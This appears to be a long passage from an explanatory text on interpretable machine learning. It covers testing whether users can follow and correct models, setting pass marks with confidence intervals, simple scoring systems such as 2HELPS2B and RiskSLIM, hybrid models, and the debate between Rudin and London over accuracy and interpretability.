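They express the first condition as a limit on how many possible rule sets a learner would have to search. With m rule templates, p basic concepts, at most j conditions per rule and n rules, this number is mⁿ × p⁽¹⁺ʲ⁾ⁿ. In their experiment, m was 4 and both p and j were 2, so each additional rule multiplied the possibilities by 32. Two rules gave about a thousand possible sets, four about a million, and seven about 34 billion. For the second condition, they estimate mental effort by counting the symbols a person has to handle while applying the rules.

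Ai and colleagues tested the idea with a disguised version of noughts and crosses, in which players claimed territories on islands. A program learned to win and produced explanations of its strategy. To win in two moves, for example, a player should create two threats at once while leaving the opponent with none. The researchers compared 29 people who studied the explanations with 29 who practised without them.

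The explanations helped people find wins in two moves. They made no difference for wins in one move, where applying the rule was no easier than seeing the win. For wins in three moves, which needed seven rules, people did worse after studying the explanations. The researchers estimated that the online participants could take in about two of these rules, and a group of students about four.

The groups were small, and three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses had shown no consistent effect. The estimates of two and four rules also come from participants' written answers in the same study, so they need testing with new participants. The experiment supports the claim that an explanation can do harm more strongly than the claim that seven rules are generally too many.

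A more accurate model can be less useful for teaching people. In the third experiment of *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (Lai, Liu and Tan, 2020), 480 people tried to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, with help from either a simple linear model or a large neural network. The linear model classified 86.3 percent of the reviews correctly, and the neural network 90.9 percent. Participants saw only the ten words in each review that were most important to the model's prediction, not the prediction itself. Some also went through a short tutorial.

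People did better when the highlighted words came from the simple model, whether or not they had taken the tutorial. Simplicity may not be the only reason. The simple model's highlights came directly from its own weights, while the neural network's came either from an approximation or from an internal measure that did not show whether a word pointed to a fake. Even with the simple model and the tutorial, people were right only about 70 percent of the time, far less often than either model alone, so letting the model decide would be better here if only accuracy mattered.

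Simple rules may also fail to convince people. For *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2019), Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim collected nearly 3,000 judgements from 390 people, who saw pairs of rules and chose the more plausible one. The rules concerned traffic accidents, the quality of life in cities, film ratings and poisonous mushrooms. The judgements gave no evidence that people preferred the shorter rules, and on two of the four topics people tended to prefer the longer ones.

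This is an objection to assuming that users will welcome the simplest model. A doctor may ignore a correct two-line rule because it seems too crude. The objection is weaker against complexity limits themselves, because Fürnkranz and colleagues distinguish a model's plausibility from its comprehensibility. They define comprehensibility by how few mistakes people make when applying the model to new cases. A long rule could be more convincing than a short one but harder to apply, and if it is wrong, people are more likely to over-rely on it because it seems plausible. Designers should therefore test whether people use a rule correctly as well as whether they accept it.

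### Setting a pass mark

The pass mark should depend on how much harm the errors users miss would do. Suppose a model handles 10,000 cases a year and gets 2 percent, or 200, wrong. If users catch 80 percent of those errors, 40 will get through. An organisation that can accept about 40 errors a year might require users to catch at least 80 percent. It also needs a limit on false alarms, because users who reject 5 percent of the 9,800 correct outputs will make 490 unnecessary corrections.

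Suppose that in a trial, users catch 54 of 60 planted errors, or 90 percent. This looks comfortably above the requirement, but with only 60 errors, luck could account for much of the difference. A 95 percent confidence interval gives the range of true catch rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. One standard formula, the Wilson interval, is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

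where p is the observed rate (0.9), n is the number of errors (60) and z is 1.96 for a 95 percent interval. The result runs from 79.9 to 95.3 percent. Since the lower end is just under 80 percent, the trial has not yet shown that users meet the requirement.

One more caught error would have been enough to pass, since 55 of 60 gives a lower end of about 82 percent. But the tester must not keep adding errors until the result passes, because each new check is another chance to pass by luck. The tester should instead plan a larger trial in advance. If users caught 108 of 120 errors, again 90 percent, the interval would run from 83 to 94 percent.

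The calculation assumes that the 60 results are independent, as they might be if 60 people each checked one error. If ten people each check six errors, the results are related, because a careful person tends to catch most of the six errors and a careless one misses several. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of results by 1 + (k − 1)r, where k is the number of results per person and r measures how similar one person's results are. With k = 6 and r = 0.2, the divisor is 2, so the 60 results count as 30 independent ones and the interval widens to 74–97 percent.

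Giving the same ten people more errors to check has a limited effect. With r = 0.2, their results can never carry more information than 50 independent ones (10 ÷ 0.2), and at a catch rate of 90 percent even that would leave the lower end of the interval below 80 percent, so the tester has to recruit more people. A trial of this size also can't certify individuals, because someone who catches six errors out of six could, by the same formula, have a true catch rate as low as 61 percent.

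### Matching the test to the job

Simulation tests take few resources, and a designer can use them to discard models that users cannot follow at all. But they are a poor measure of whether users will catch errors. In the apartment experiments, the people who predicted the model's outputs best were no better at correcting its worst mistakes. Tests should therefore reproduce the tasks users do at work.

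| What the user has to do | Suitable test |
|---|---|
| Anticipate what the system will do next | Simulation, including unusual cases |
| Apply the model's rules when the computer is down | Simulation from memory |
| Confirm that a decision followed the rules | Verification |
| Tell people what would change a decision | Changed input |
| Justify a decision to the person affected | Stating the rule in the user's own words |
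| Reject or correct bad advice | Planted errors among correct outputs |
| Take over before an error does harm | Planted errors with a deadline, during normal work |

Many jobs need more than one of these tests. A nurse who uses a monitor to watch for sepsis has to notice a wrong reading, respond in time and work without the monitor if it fails. For a language model, whose workings no user can follow, planted errors and timed tests are the most useful.

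Users' own reports of whether they understand or trust a system are easier to collect than test results, but they are a poor substitute. In the study by Baer and colleagues, about 40 percent of the people with the two least accurate overlays agreed that they understood how the AI worked, although these groups did little better than chance. Across all four groups, self-ratings were only weakly related to performance.

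Stated trust does not reliably predict behaviour either. In the first apartment experiment, people expressed slightly more confidence in the small visible model than in the large hidden one, but followed both equally closely. In another experiment by Lai and colleagues, about 90 percent of the people who took the most popular tutorial found it useful, yet they were no better at spotting fake reviews than those who took the others.

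Users' opinions are still useful for finding out what makes a system tiring or awkward. Lage and colleagues found that people's ratings of difficulty largely matched the time they took. A designer can use such ratings to improve a display and then test whether users catch more errors with it.

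## Building a model within a complexity limit

Once tests with users have produced a complexity limit, developers can build it into training, so that the computer considers only models those users can handle. Training normally means searching for the model that makes the smallest errors on past cases. The limit adds a condition to that search:

minimise (1/n) × Σ L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ)), subject to C(f) ≤ K

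Here f is the model, n is the number of past cases, and xᵢ and yᵢ are the inputs and outcome of case i. L is the penalty for a wrong prediction, and Σ adds up the penalties over all cases. C(f) is the model's complexity, and K is the limit.

Many training programs penalize complexity instead of setting a maximum. *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees* (Schwartz, Berton and van Erven, 2026) applies a penalty of 0.01 for each leaf, or end point, of a tree, so an extra leaf improves the score only if it removes errors in more than 1 percent of cases. But a large tree can still score well if its accuracy outweighs the penalty. The paper also limits depth to ten levels, which allows up to 1,024 leaves. If tests have shown that staff can follow 12 leaves, the developer should set 12 as the maximum.

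### Four kinds of simple model

| Model | What the limit counts | What the user has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring system | Inputs and the size of the points | Add a few whole numbers and look up the total |
| Rule list | Rules and conditions per rule | Read from the top and stop at the first rule that applies |
| Decision tree | Levels and leaves | Answer one question per level |
| Additive model | Inputs | Read a value off one curve per input and add the values |

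A user may have to answer only four questions per case with a 16-leaf decision tree, but has to consider every item in a scoring system. But the scoring system shows directly how much a factor such as age counts, while in a tree age may appear on several branches and have a different effect on each.

Rules in a rule list are easy to misquote because each one applies only to cases that the earlier rules did not cover, so it can be wrong when read alone. Falling rule lists, which *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020) contrasts with scoring systems, order groups from highest risk to lowest, so a nurse looking for the most urgent patients can stop after the first few rules.

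Additive models can capture a risk that rises slowly until age 60 and steeply after that. Few people can add up decimals from six curves in their heads, so users need a computer to get the output. They can still check the curves for any that make no medical sense.

### A score worked out by hand

Scoring systems have existed for nearly a century and are common in medicine, criminal justice and lending. Suppose a hospital wants to predict which patients will fall during their stay.

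| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Fell in the past year | 2 |
| Aged 80 or over | 1 |
| Takes sleeping tablets | 1 |
| Walks steadily without help | −1 |

| Total | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of a fall | 2% | 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% |

A woman of 83 fell last winter, takes no sleeping tablets and walks steadily. Her total is 2 + 1 + 0 − 1 = 2, which means a risk of 27 percent. A patient who differed from her only in taking sleeping tablets would have 3 points and a risk of 50 percent.

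The second table comes from the formula risk = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(3 − t)), where t is the total and e is about 2.718. The 3 sets the baseline, and each additional point multiplies the odds of a fall by e. The nurse needs only the two tables.

### Rounding a regression

Jung, Concannon and colleagues (2017), in *Simple Rules for Complex Decisions*, describe a way to make such a score that needs only basic statistics:

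1. Select. Start with no inputs and keep adding the one that improves the predictions most, until there are k of them.
2. Regress. Fit a logistic regression, a linear model for probabilities, to these inputs. This gives each input j a decimal weight βⱼ.
3. Round. Turn each weight into points with the formula wⱼ = Round(M × βⱼ ÷ max|βᵢ|), where max|βᵢ| is the size of the largest weight and M is the highest number of points allowed.

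The complexity limit consists of k and M. Suppose a regression for the hospital gave weights of 1.7 for an earlier fall, 0.8 for age, 0.6 for sleeping tablets and −0.9 for steady walking. With M = 2, the formula multiplies each weight by 2 ÷ 1.7 and rounds the results to 2, 1, 1 and −1, which are the points in the table.

Jung and colleagues used 165,000 court cases to make a score for the risk that a defendant will miss a court date. They chose its two inputs because experts already knew they were important. Defendants get 0 to 8 points for age, with the most for those under 21, and 0 to 10 points for past missed court dates. A judge using a threshold of 10.5 would release a 35-year-old with one missed date (2 + 6 = 8) and set bail for a 23-year-old with the same record (6 + 6 = 12). The researchers estimate that this rule would release 84 percent of defendants without bail instead of 69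 percent, while the share who miss a court date would rise only from 13.3 to 13.6 percent.

### Searching for the best score directly

Rounding can spoil a good regression because it changes the weights without checking what happens to the predictions. RiskSLIM, the method that Ustun and Rudin (2016) present in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, searches among the whole-number scores themselves:

minimise (1/n) × Σ log(1 + e^(−yᵢsᵢ)), where sᵢ = λ₀ + Σ λⱼxᵢⱼ

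subject to: at most R of the λⱼ differ from zero, and each is a whole number from −5 to 5

In this formula, λⱼ is the number of points for input j, and xᵢⱼ is the value of that input in case i, usually 1 if the item applies and 0 if it doesn't. The baseline λ₀ is −3 in the fall score and doesn't count towards the limit R. The term sᵢ is the total for case i, including the baseline, and yᵢ is 1 if the event happened and −1 if it didn't. A patient with a total of 3 adds 0.05 to the sum if she falls and 3.05 if she doesn't, so confident mistakes add the most. The full version also includes a tiny penalty for each input.

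Trying every score would take too long. There are about 505 million ways to choose six inputs out of 87, and a million ways to assign non-zero points between −5 and 5 to each set of six. RiskSLIM therefore divides the possible scores into groups and calculates a lower bound on the error within each group. If the bound is higher than the error of the best score found so far, the program discards the whole group. Once no remaining group can contain a better score, the program has proved that its score is the best within the limit.

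The two teams seem to disagree about whether this effort is worthwhile. Jung and colleagues compared their method with SLIM, a predecessor of RiskSLIM, on 22 datasets. With up to five inputs, both methods averaged 86 percent accuracy, although SLIM had up to six hours per model and theirs finished almost instantly. Ustun and Rudin compared RiskSLIM with the kind of rounding Jung and colleagues use, on six datasets and also with up to five inputs. They found large differences in calibration error, the average gap between the predicted risk and the share of people to whom the event happened. The error ranged from 8 to 30 percentage points with rounding and from 1 to 12 with RiskSLIM.

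The fall score shows how both results can be right. Suppose the regression's baseline was −2.8, which gives the 83-year-old woman a 23 percent risk. If the hospital allows up to 5 points, the rounding formula gives 5, 2, 2 and −3 points, and the baseline becomes −8. Her total is now −4, which the logistic formula converts to a 2 percent risk. Multiplying all the weights by about three hardly changes the order of the patients, but it pushes the predicted risks towards 0 and 100 percent.

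Rounding is therefore adequate for a yes-or-no decision at a tested threshold, but a doctor who chooses a treatment by the percentage needs a calibrated score. A developer can correct the percentages after rounding. Ustun and Rudin found that this helped but could not restore information lost in rounding. In data on a bank's marketing calls, plain rounding turned every weight into zero, so every client had the same predicted chance of opening an account, 11.9 percent. The calibration error was tiny because 11.3 percent of clients did open one, but the score could not show which clients were more likely to do so.

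RiskSLIM's proof also helps people negotiate the limit. If the best possible score with four inputs is too inaccurate, the developer knows the cause is the limit, not the method. However, RiskSLIM proved its score to be the best within 20 minutes on only two of the six datasets.

### 2HELPS2B, a score in use

Patients in intensive care can have seizures without visible convulsions. Doctors look for them with an electroencephalogram (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Monitoring everyone for days would take too many machines and staff. Ustun and Rudin worked with Massachusetts General Hospital on a score for deciding who needs it, using 5,427 recordings with 87 possible inputs. They set a limit of six inputs and required that known risk factors never lower the score. The result was 2HELPS2B:

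| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| A repeating pattern with a frequency above 2 per second | 1 |
| Isolated epilepsy-like discharges | 1 |
| Any of three specified repeating patterns | 1 |
| Fast, sharp or rhythmic activity on top of those patterns | 1 |
| An earlier seizure | 1 |
| Brief bursts of rhythmic activity | 2 |

The predicted risk is below 5 percent for 0 points, 12 percent for 1, 27 percent for 2, 50 percent for 3, and above 95 percent for 6 or more. These figures come from the formula used for the fall score. On recordings held back from training, the calibration error averaged 2.7 percentage points and the AUC was 0.819.

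The doctors later asked for a version with at most four inputs. They preferred it to the five-input version, despite its lower AUC (0.801 compared with 0.816), because the fifth input could take a long time to assess. The number of inputs can thus understate how much work a model requires from its users. For example, the third item in the table is a single input, but a doctor may have to look for three patterns to answer it.

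*Optimization of continuous EEG monitoring in the inpatient setting* (Valaparla, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) describes a Texas hospital system that added the 2HELPS2B score to its EEG reports. The recommended monitoring time was 1 hour for 0 points, 12 hours for 1 and 24 hours for 2. The study reports that monitoring of these low-risk patients fell by 22.5 percent, short of the hospitals' 30 percent target. But its averages for each score imply a fall of about 15 percent, from 26.6 to 22.6 hours. The 22.5 percent figure matches the drop from December, the month with the longest monitoring before the change, to February, the month with the shortest after it.

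Doctors often did not follow the recommendation. Patients with 0 points spent an average of 16.4 hours on the monitor instead of the recommended one. Valaparla and colleagues suggest that doctors keep monitoring heavily sedated patients for longer, and it is uncertain how well the score works for them.

None of the 101 low-risk patients had a seizure during monitoring, and all 18 adults who did had scored above 2. By the score's own percentages, about 17 of the 101 should have had seizures. The score may overestimate the risk for patients on ordinary wards, or some seizures may have happened after monitoring stopped. The percentages fitted better in a study from Taiwan, *Predicting Seizure Risk from Routine Electroencephalographs in Medical Intensive Care Units* (Hsiao, Chang and colleagues, 2025), which applied the score to recordings of 20 to 30 minutes. Seizures followed 12 percent of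 the recordings with 1 point and all five recordings with 4 or more.

### Inputs that users understand

Even a score with few inputs is of little use to people who don't know what the inputs mean. A neurologist can recognise the patterns in 2HELPS2B, but most ward doctors can only read the total the neurologist reports.

Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Explanations*, tried to choose a model's inputs partly by how well people understood them. They used data on telephone customers to predict who would switch companies, and medical measurements to predict who smokes. For each input, raters answered eight or nine questions about how well they understood it and its connection with the outcome. After the researchers removed incomplete and hasty answers, 54 raters remained. The computer then picked the ten most predictive inputs and kept the five that raters understood best.

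The comparison models used the five most predictive inputs, whether or not people understood them. The table gives balanced accuracy (the average of the percentages correct in the two classes) for a decision tree and a random forest, a black-box model that combines many trees.

| | Five most predictive inputs | Five best understood of the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Customers, decision tree | 74.56% | 73.08% |
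| Customers, random forest | 75.05% | 75.26% |
| Smokers, decision tree | 76.05% | 75.57% |
| Smokers, random forest | 75.70% | 75.49% |

The largest loss was 1.5 percentage points. Since Rossberg and colleagues divided the data into training and test cases only once, differences of this size could be due to chance. The results suggest that developers can often replace an obscure input with little loss of performance, at least when several inputs carry similar information.

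The researchers have not yet tested the explanations on users, so it is less clear whether users benefit. The raters were volunteers rather than the intended users, and they judged their own understanding, which earlier experiments showed to be a poor guide to performance. Surprisingly, they rated hearing in the left ear as the least understandable medical input, probably because they didn't know the scale of measurement. The method also dropped "tenure" (how long a customer had been with the company), although it was the most important input in both original customer models. Renaming it might have been better. Before removing an input, a developer should try adding a clearer name, a unit and a normal range, none of which affects accuracy.

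### Simple rules with a black box for the rest

A hybrid model answers the easier cases with simple rules and passes the others to a black box. The limit then applies to the share of cases that users can't follow:

minimise R(f, b), subject to U(f) ≤ t

Here f is the simple model, b is the black box, R is the error rate of the two together, U is the share of cases f passes to b, and t is the ceiling on that share. With t = 0.2, users can follow at least 80 percent of the training cases from input to output. The simple model also selects which cases to pass on, so users can always see why a case went to the black box.

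Earlier hybrids used linear models or rules, and Schwartz and colleagues extended the idea to decision trees. In their easiest method, the developer grows an ordinary tree and then decides for each leaf whether to use its prediction or pass its cases to the black box. Each case passed on adds a penalty, λ, to the number of errors. Suppose 100 training cases reach a leaf, and the leaf's prediction is wrong for 20 of them while the black box is wrong for 5. With λ = 0.1, passing them on gives a total of 5 + 100 × 0.1 = 15, which is less than 20, so the black box handles these cases. With λ = 0.2, the total is 25, so the developer uses the leaf's prediction.

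The researchers also tried two elaborate methods that take the black box into account while the tree grows. The average results of all the methods over 15 datasets were within 0.6 percentage points of one another, so a developer can usually start with standard software. The elaborate methods did better on artificial data in which the black box was much more accurate in some regions than in others.

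Schwartz and colleagues also used a hybrid to identify 200 species of birds in photographs. A neural network first estimated 112 visible features, and a tree with up to eight levels used these to name the species or pass the picture to a black box. The tree named the species in 57 percent of the pictures without the black box, and the hybrid was as accurate as an existing system that used a network with about 60,000 weights in place of the tree. A birdwatcher can't follow how the first network detected a feature but can look at the photograph and see whether the feature is there.

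For the other 43 percent, the only explanation users get is why the picture was passed on. Simple rules tend to do badly on these cases, and people may find them hard too. A hospital that can explain 90 percent of its decisions still needs a way to catch errors in the rest.

### What the user still cannot check

A nurse can check that a patient's points add up to 3 but can't tell from the score sheet whether an item deserves two points or one. That depends on the training data, and even people who know the job well may not know how the developers defined the outcome in that data.

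Hospitals use the Johns Hopkins Fall Risk Assessment Tool, in which nurses record 18 items. In *An interpretable data-driven approach to optimizing clinical fall risk assessment*, Ganjkhanloo, Springer and colleagues (2025) recalculated the tool's points so that no item could lower the score and a more serious level of a problem could not count for less than a milder one. With the same items, the AUC rose from 0.86 to 0.90. The new points are decimals, such as 0.6 instead of 1 for patients in their sixties, which makes them harder to add by hand.

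The AUC measures how well the tool separates the patients the researchers classed as high-risk from those they classed as low-risk, not how well it predicts falls. Because falls are rare and precautions prevent some of them, the researchers mostly counted patients as high-risk if they had received many costly precautions, such as bed alarms and constant observation. Of the 498 hospital stays with a fall, 108 were in the low-risk group. The new points therefore partly reproduce the staff's earlier judgements about who needed protection, and a nurse could apply them for years without noticing this.

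The bail data cannot show whether defendants who waited in jail would have come to court if a judge had released them. Jung and colleagues estimated these missing outcomes, and the estimates changed little when they assumed that judges had known something relevant that was not in the files. A judge using the score cannot repeat that check.

Even the meaning of a percentage can be unclear. Ustun and Rudin's data covered seizures in the next 24 hours, but QxMD's online calculator, *2HELPS2B Score*, gives nearly identical percentages for 72 hours. Valaparla and colleagues call a score of 2 low-risk, while Hsiao and colleagues call it high-risk. According to QxMD, the score does not apply after a cardiac arrest, but about 7 percent of the low-risk patients in Texas were being monitored because they had had one.

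Developers can close some of these gaps by printing the outcome, the time window, which patients were excluded and the source of the data next to the points. They should also state that the points describe associations. The fall score assigns a higher risk to patients who take sleeping tablets, but this does not show that stopping the tablets would prevent a fall.

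## Measuring how much accuracy the limit costs

After building the best model within a complexity limit, the next step for a developer is to compare it with the best model available without the limit. Restricting the search to models with C(f) ≤ K can never reduce the smallest possible error on the training data, because an unrestricted search also includes those models. But the restriction may barely increase that error. The simpler model sometimes does better on new cases, because a complex one can pick up accidental patterns in the training data.

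### A fair comparison

Both models need the same training and test cases, and developers should put equal effort into tuning them, which means trying out settings such as the depth of a decision tree. Rudin notes that changing one method's settings can affect accuracy more than switching to another method. A researcher who tunes a new neural network carefully but leaves the simple model on default settings can create a false accuracy gap. Journals encourage this, in her view, because they often reject papers that report small gains. The simple model should also come from a modern method, because older programs for building rules may use 200 conditions where five would be just as accurate.

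The test cases should come from the place where people will use the model. Rudin cites a neural network for chest X-rays that responded to the word "portable" on the image, which indicated the type of X-ray machine. Responding to this word would raise the model's score in a test at the same hospital, but the model could fail at a hospital with different equipment.

Results are easiest to judge as extra errors per 1,000 cases. Suppose both models classify the same n cases. In b of them only the simple model is wrong, and in c of them only the black box is wrong. The difference in error rates and its 95 percent margin are

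(b − c) ÷ n ± 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) ÷ n

With n = 1,000, b = 40 and c = 27, the simple model makes 13 extra errors per 1,000 cases, but the margin of error is 16, so the true difference could be zero. With ten times as many cases and the same proportions, the margin shrinks to 5 per 1,000, so the simple model is clearly less accurate.

### Counting errors by type

An extra false alarm rarely does the same harm as an extra missed case, so the two need to be counted separately. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (Pollack, Daillak and colleagues, 2026) provides the numbers to do this for kidney transplants. Nearly 30 percent of the kidneys recovered from deceased donors in the US in 2023 were never transplanted. The organisations that place kidneys offer each one to patients in a fixed priority order, and the kidney deteriorates while they wait for a patient to accept it. They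 can depart from the order to save a kidney that is hard to place, but this is unfair to the patients they skip.

The researchers built a system that predicts whether a patient will accept a kidney within the first 100 offers. They set a penalty of 1 for keeping a hard-to-place kidney in the standard order, and a penalty of β = 0.5 for needlessly taking an easy-to-place one out of order. If p is the probability of early acceptance, the expected penalty is 1 − p for staying in order and βp for leaving it. The two are equal at p = 1 ÷ (1 + β), or two thirds, so a kidney should stay in order if p is at least that high.

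The system combines a decision tree with 80 rules taken from a random forest. Each part calculates a 99 percent confidence interval for p and recommends an action only if the whole interval lies on one side of two thirds. For one group of kidneys the tree's interval ran from 49 to 71 percent, so it made no recommendation. If neither part makes a recommendation, or their recommendations conflict, the system defers the case. It resolved 93.5 percent of the 21,574 test kidneys. The study used XGBoost, a black-box model that combines many decision trees, to decide the other 6.5 percent, though in practice a person could decide them. XGBoost was also the standard of comparison.

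The average cost was 9.1 percent higher than with XGBoost alone. Converting the published error rates into cases shows what this means:

| Per 1,000 kidneys | XGBoost | Interpretable system with deferral |
|---|---|---|
| Hard-to-place kidneys kept in the standard order | 77 | 87 |
| Easy-to-place kidneys taken out of order | 108 | 111 |
| All errors | 185 | 198 |
| Total cost | 131 | 143 |

Most of the 13 extra errors are of the more harmful type. The system also flagged only 1,920 of the 2,738 good-quality kidneys that had gone to waste, while XGBoost flagged 2,079. A hospital might find missing 159 more of these kidneys harder to accept than a 9.1 percent rise in an abstract cost.

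About two thirds of the additional cost came from the 14 percent of kidneys for which only one of the two parts made a recommendation. If the system had passed these kidneys to XGBoost as well, the additional cost would have fallen to about 3 percent, but the rules would have decided only 79 percent of cases.

The loss also depends on how strict the limit is. A rule using only the standard index of kidney quality made 76 more errors per 1,000 than XGBoost, and the decision tree on its own made 27 more. The combined system came closest to XGBoost, but its recommendations drew on 113 rules even after the researchers merged similar branches. A coordinator can read the few rules that apply to one kidney but could hardly keep all 113 in mind. If the limit were based on what coordinators can handle, the loss would probably be larger than 13 errors per 1,000.

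Two features of the study make its numbers less certain as a forecast. Pollack and colleagues randomly divided donors from the same years into training and test cases, although some of the rules refer to the year of recovery. Training on earlier years and testing on later ones would have been closer to real use. The system also learned from patients' and surgeons' past decisions, which may not have been right. When the researchers had an AI agent compare the 113 rules with medical literature, it suggested reversing eight. Six of those concerned kidneys with acute injury, which recent studies suggest can do well after a transplant. A model that repeated past decisions to decline such kidneys would score well on this test.

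### Rudin's case against the trade-off

Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate, at least for structured data with meaningful inputs, such as a table of ages, test results and past offences. Many researchers assume this trade-off exists. She criticises a well-known chart from DARPA, the US military's research agency, that shows accuracy falling smoothly as models become easier to explain. The chart has no units on its axes and isn't based on data.

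Her main counterexample is a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. The messy records included repair notes and accounts of cables from the 1890s. On a fixed version of the data, the methods differed by at most 1 percent. Being able to interpret the models helped the team find errors in the data and false assumptions about how people had recorded it. Correcting these improved the predictions significantly, a benefit that a comparison on fixed data would not have measured. In the end, the most accurate models were simple ones.

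In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held a competition in which entrants had to build a black box to predict loan defaults and then explain it. Rudin reports that interpretable models performed just as well on the data, and a team that submitted one won a prize. The three-rule model's match with COMPAS is weaker evidence that complex machine-learned models add little, because experts designed COMPAS by hand and, according to Rudin, it would probably be interpretable if its owner published it. Rudin bases that claim on other studies of re-arrest, in which standard and interpretable methods were about equally accurate.

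Rudin proposes banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. This would at least produce the measurements this dispute depends on. The stronger rule is difficult to apply, as Rudin partly acknowledges, because building a good interpretable model takes expertise and computing time that many organisations lack. A regulator would have to decide who must search for an equally good interpretable model, and for how long, before concluding that none exists.

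### Why an accurate simple model may exist

The theoretical support for Rudin's position comes from the Rashomon set, named after a film in which witnesses give different but plausible accounts of the same event. The set contains all models that are almost as accurate as the best one:

{f : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε}

Here L is the average error, f* is the best model of the type under consideration, and ε is the extra error someone will accept. With ε = 0.01, the set contains every model that makes at most 10 more errors per 1,000 cases than the best. If any of them also satisfies C(f) ≤ K, the complexity limit raises the average error by at most ε.

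*On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) gives conditions under which a simple model is likely to be nearly as accurate as the best complex one. Suppose that every complex model has a simple one within a distance δ, where distance measures how much their predictions differ. If the Rashomon set, the set of models with nearly the best accuracy, contains some model together with everything within δ of it, then it must also contain a simple model. The argument fails if the set is too small or if simple models cannot closely match the predictions of complex ones. It also proves only that a simple model exists, and finding one may take a long search.

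Noise tends to make the set of good models larger. An outcome is noisy if it depends partly on things that are not in the data, as when a defendant misses a court date because the bus broke down. No model can predict such events, and many different models end up with similar error rates. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) describes how analysts move to a simpler class of models when they notice that complex ones perform poorly on new, noisy cases. Moving to this smaller class removes a much larger share of the bad models than of the good ones. A larger share of the remaining models is therefore accurate, and the analyst may then find an even simpler model that works. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) cautions that problems with little noise may have fewer good models to choose from.

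The Rashomon set is hard to measure directly, but *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) recommends a quick check in which a developer runs several different methods, such as logistic regression, random forests and neural networks, on the same data. If they perform about equally well, the set is probably large, and a search for a simple model is worth the effort. If a neural network is much more accurate than the other methods, the developer should expect the limit to reduce accuracy substantially. The check is only a rule of thumb because it relies on a correlation.

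### The case for accuracy

London's defence of black boxes in medicine starts with the patients harmed by extra errors. If a hospital network reads 100,000 scans a year, 13 extra errors per 1,000 mean 1,300 patients with a missed disease or an unnecessary follow-up. London therefore calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless there is concrete assurance that other benefits to patients make up for the risk.

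London also questions how much an understandable model is worth. Surgeons long performed radical mastectomies on the theory that removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning, but clinical trials later showed that the theory was false. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer who took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A developed more cancer than those who didn't. Doctors could follow the reasoning behind both treatments, but it misled them. London would instead approve each AI system only for specific tasks, after testing it on varied data and comparing it with standard care in trials that measure patient outcomes.

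*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (Selbæk and Hammer, 2026) compared four types of black box with an additive model on 13 public datasets, on subjects such as heart disease, spam and wine quality. For yes-or-no outcomes, the black boxes had an average AUC of 0.917, the additive model 0.900 and a linear model 0.883. In 1,000 random pairs of one positive and one negative case, the black boxes would rank about 17 more pairs correctly than the additive model. These figures can't be converted into extra errors per 1,000 cases without choosing a threshold for calling a case positive.

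Selbæk and Hammer also turned explanations of the black boxes into models. They used SHAP, a widely used method that divides each prediction into contributions from the individual inputs. They drew a curve of these contributions for each input and added the curves up. The resulting model had an AUC of 0.895, almost as high as the additive model's. They conclude that an organisation can keep the black box's accuracy and still show users nearly everything an interpretable model would have shown. They therefore favour black boxes with explanations, but say this doesn't settle the debate, which also involves people's ability to audit and contest decisions.

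Their evidence does not refute Rudin's objection that an explanation may be wrong in a particular case. The SHAP curves reproduced only about 80 percent of the variation in the black boxes' outputs, whereas an additive model's curves show exactly how it computes its output. Interpretable methods can also do better than the additive model tested, which could not represent interactions, where the effect of one input depends on another. The paper attributes the remaining accuracy gap to these interactions, and a readable model can include a few of them.

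### The asthma rule

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) gives the best-known example of such a model. The example goes back to a 1990s project that tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

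Another method in the project produced readable rules, including one that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. This pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that sent them home as low-risk would have removed the care that kept them alive.

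The team assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They could have corrected it, for example by removing asthma from the inputs. But they could not tell what else the networks had learned, so they chose logistic regression despite its lower accuracy.

A test set could not have revealed the danger, because the test patients had received the same care as the training patients. Suppose that 5 percent of asthma patients die with immediate intensive care and 20 percent would die without it. A model that predicts 5 percent scores well on the test set, because hardly any asthma patients in it went without that care. If a doctor corrects the prediction to 20 percent, the measured accuracy falls, although the model is now safer for deciding whom to admit. Part of a black box's apparent accuracy may therefore come from patterns the hospital would not want it to use.

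Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a readable model on data from 14,199 of these patients. It had a curve or step function for each of its 46 inputs and ten heat maps for interactions between pairs of inputs. One showed that cancer raised the risk most in the youngest patients. The model's AUC was 0.857, slightly above the 0.849 of the best black box they tested, so interpretability did not reduce accuracy in this comparison.

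The model contained the asthma pattern and also rated patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain as low-risk, perhaps because they too had received faster care. The curve for heart rate had an odd shape because the data recorded all normal rates as zero. Caruana and colleagues could repair a term by redrawing its curve or setting it to zero, without retraining the model. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an abstract for a meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, Caruana suggests that the neural network from the 1990s had probably learned about chest pain and heart disease too. Nobody had noticed, because the rule-based method had not produced rules about them.

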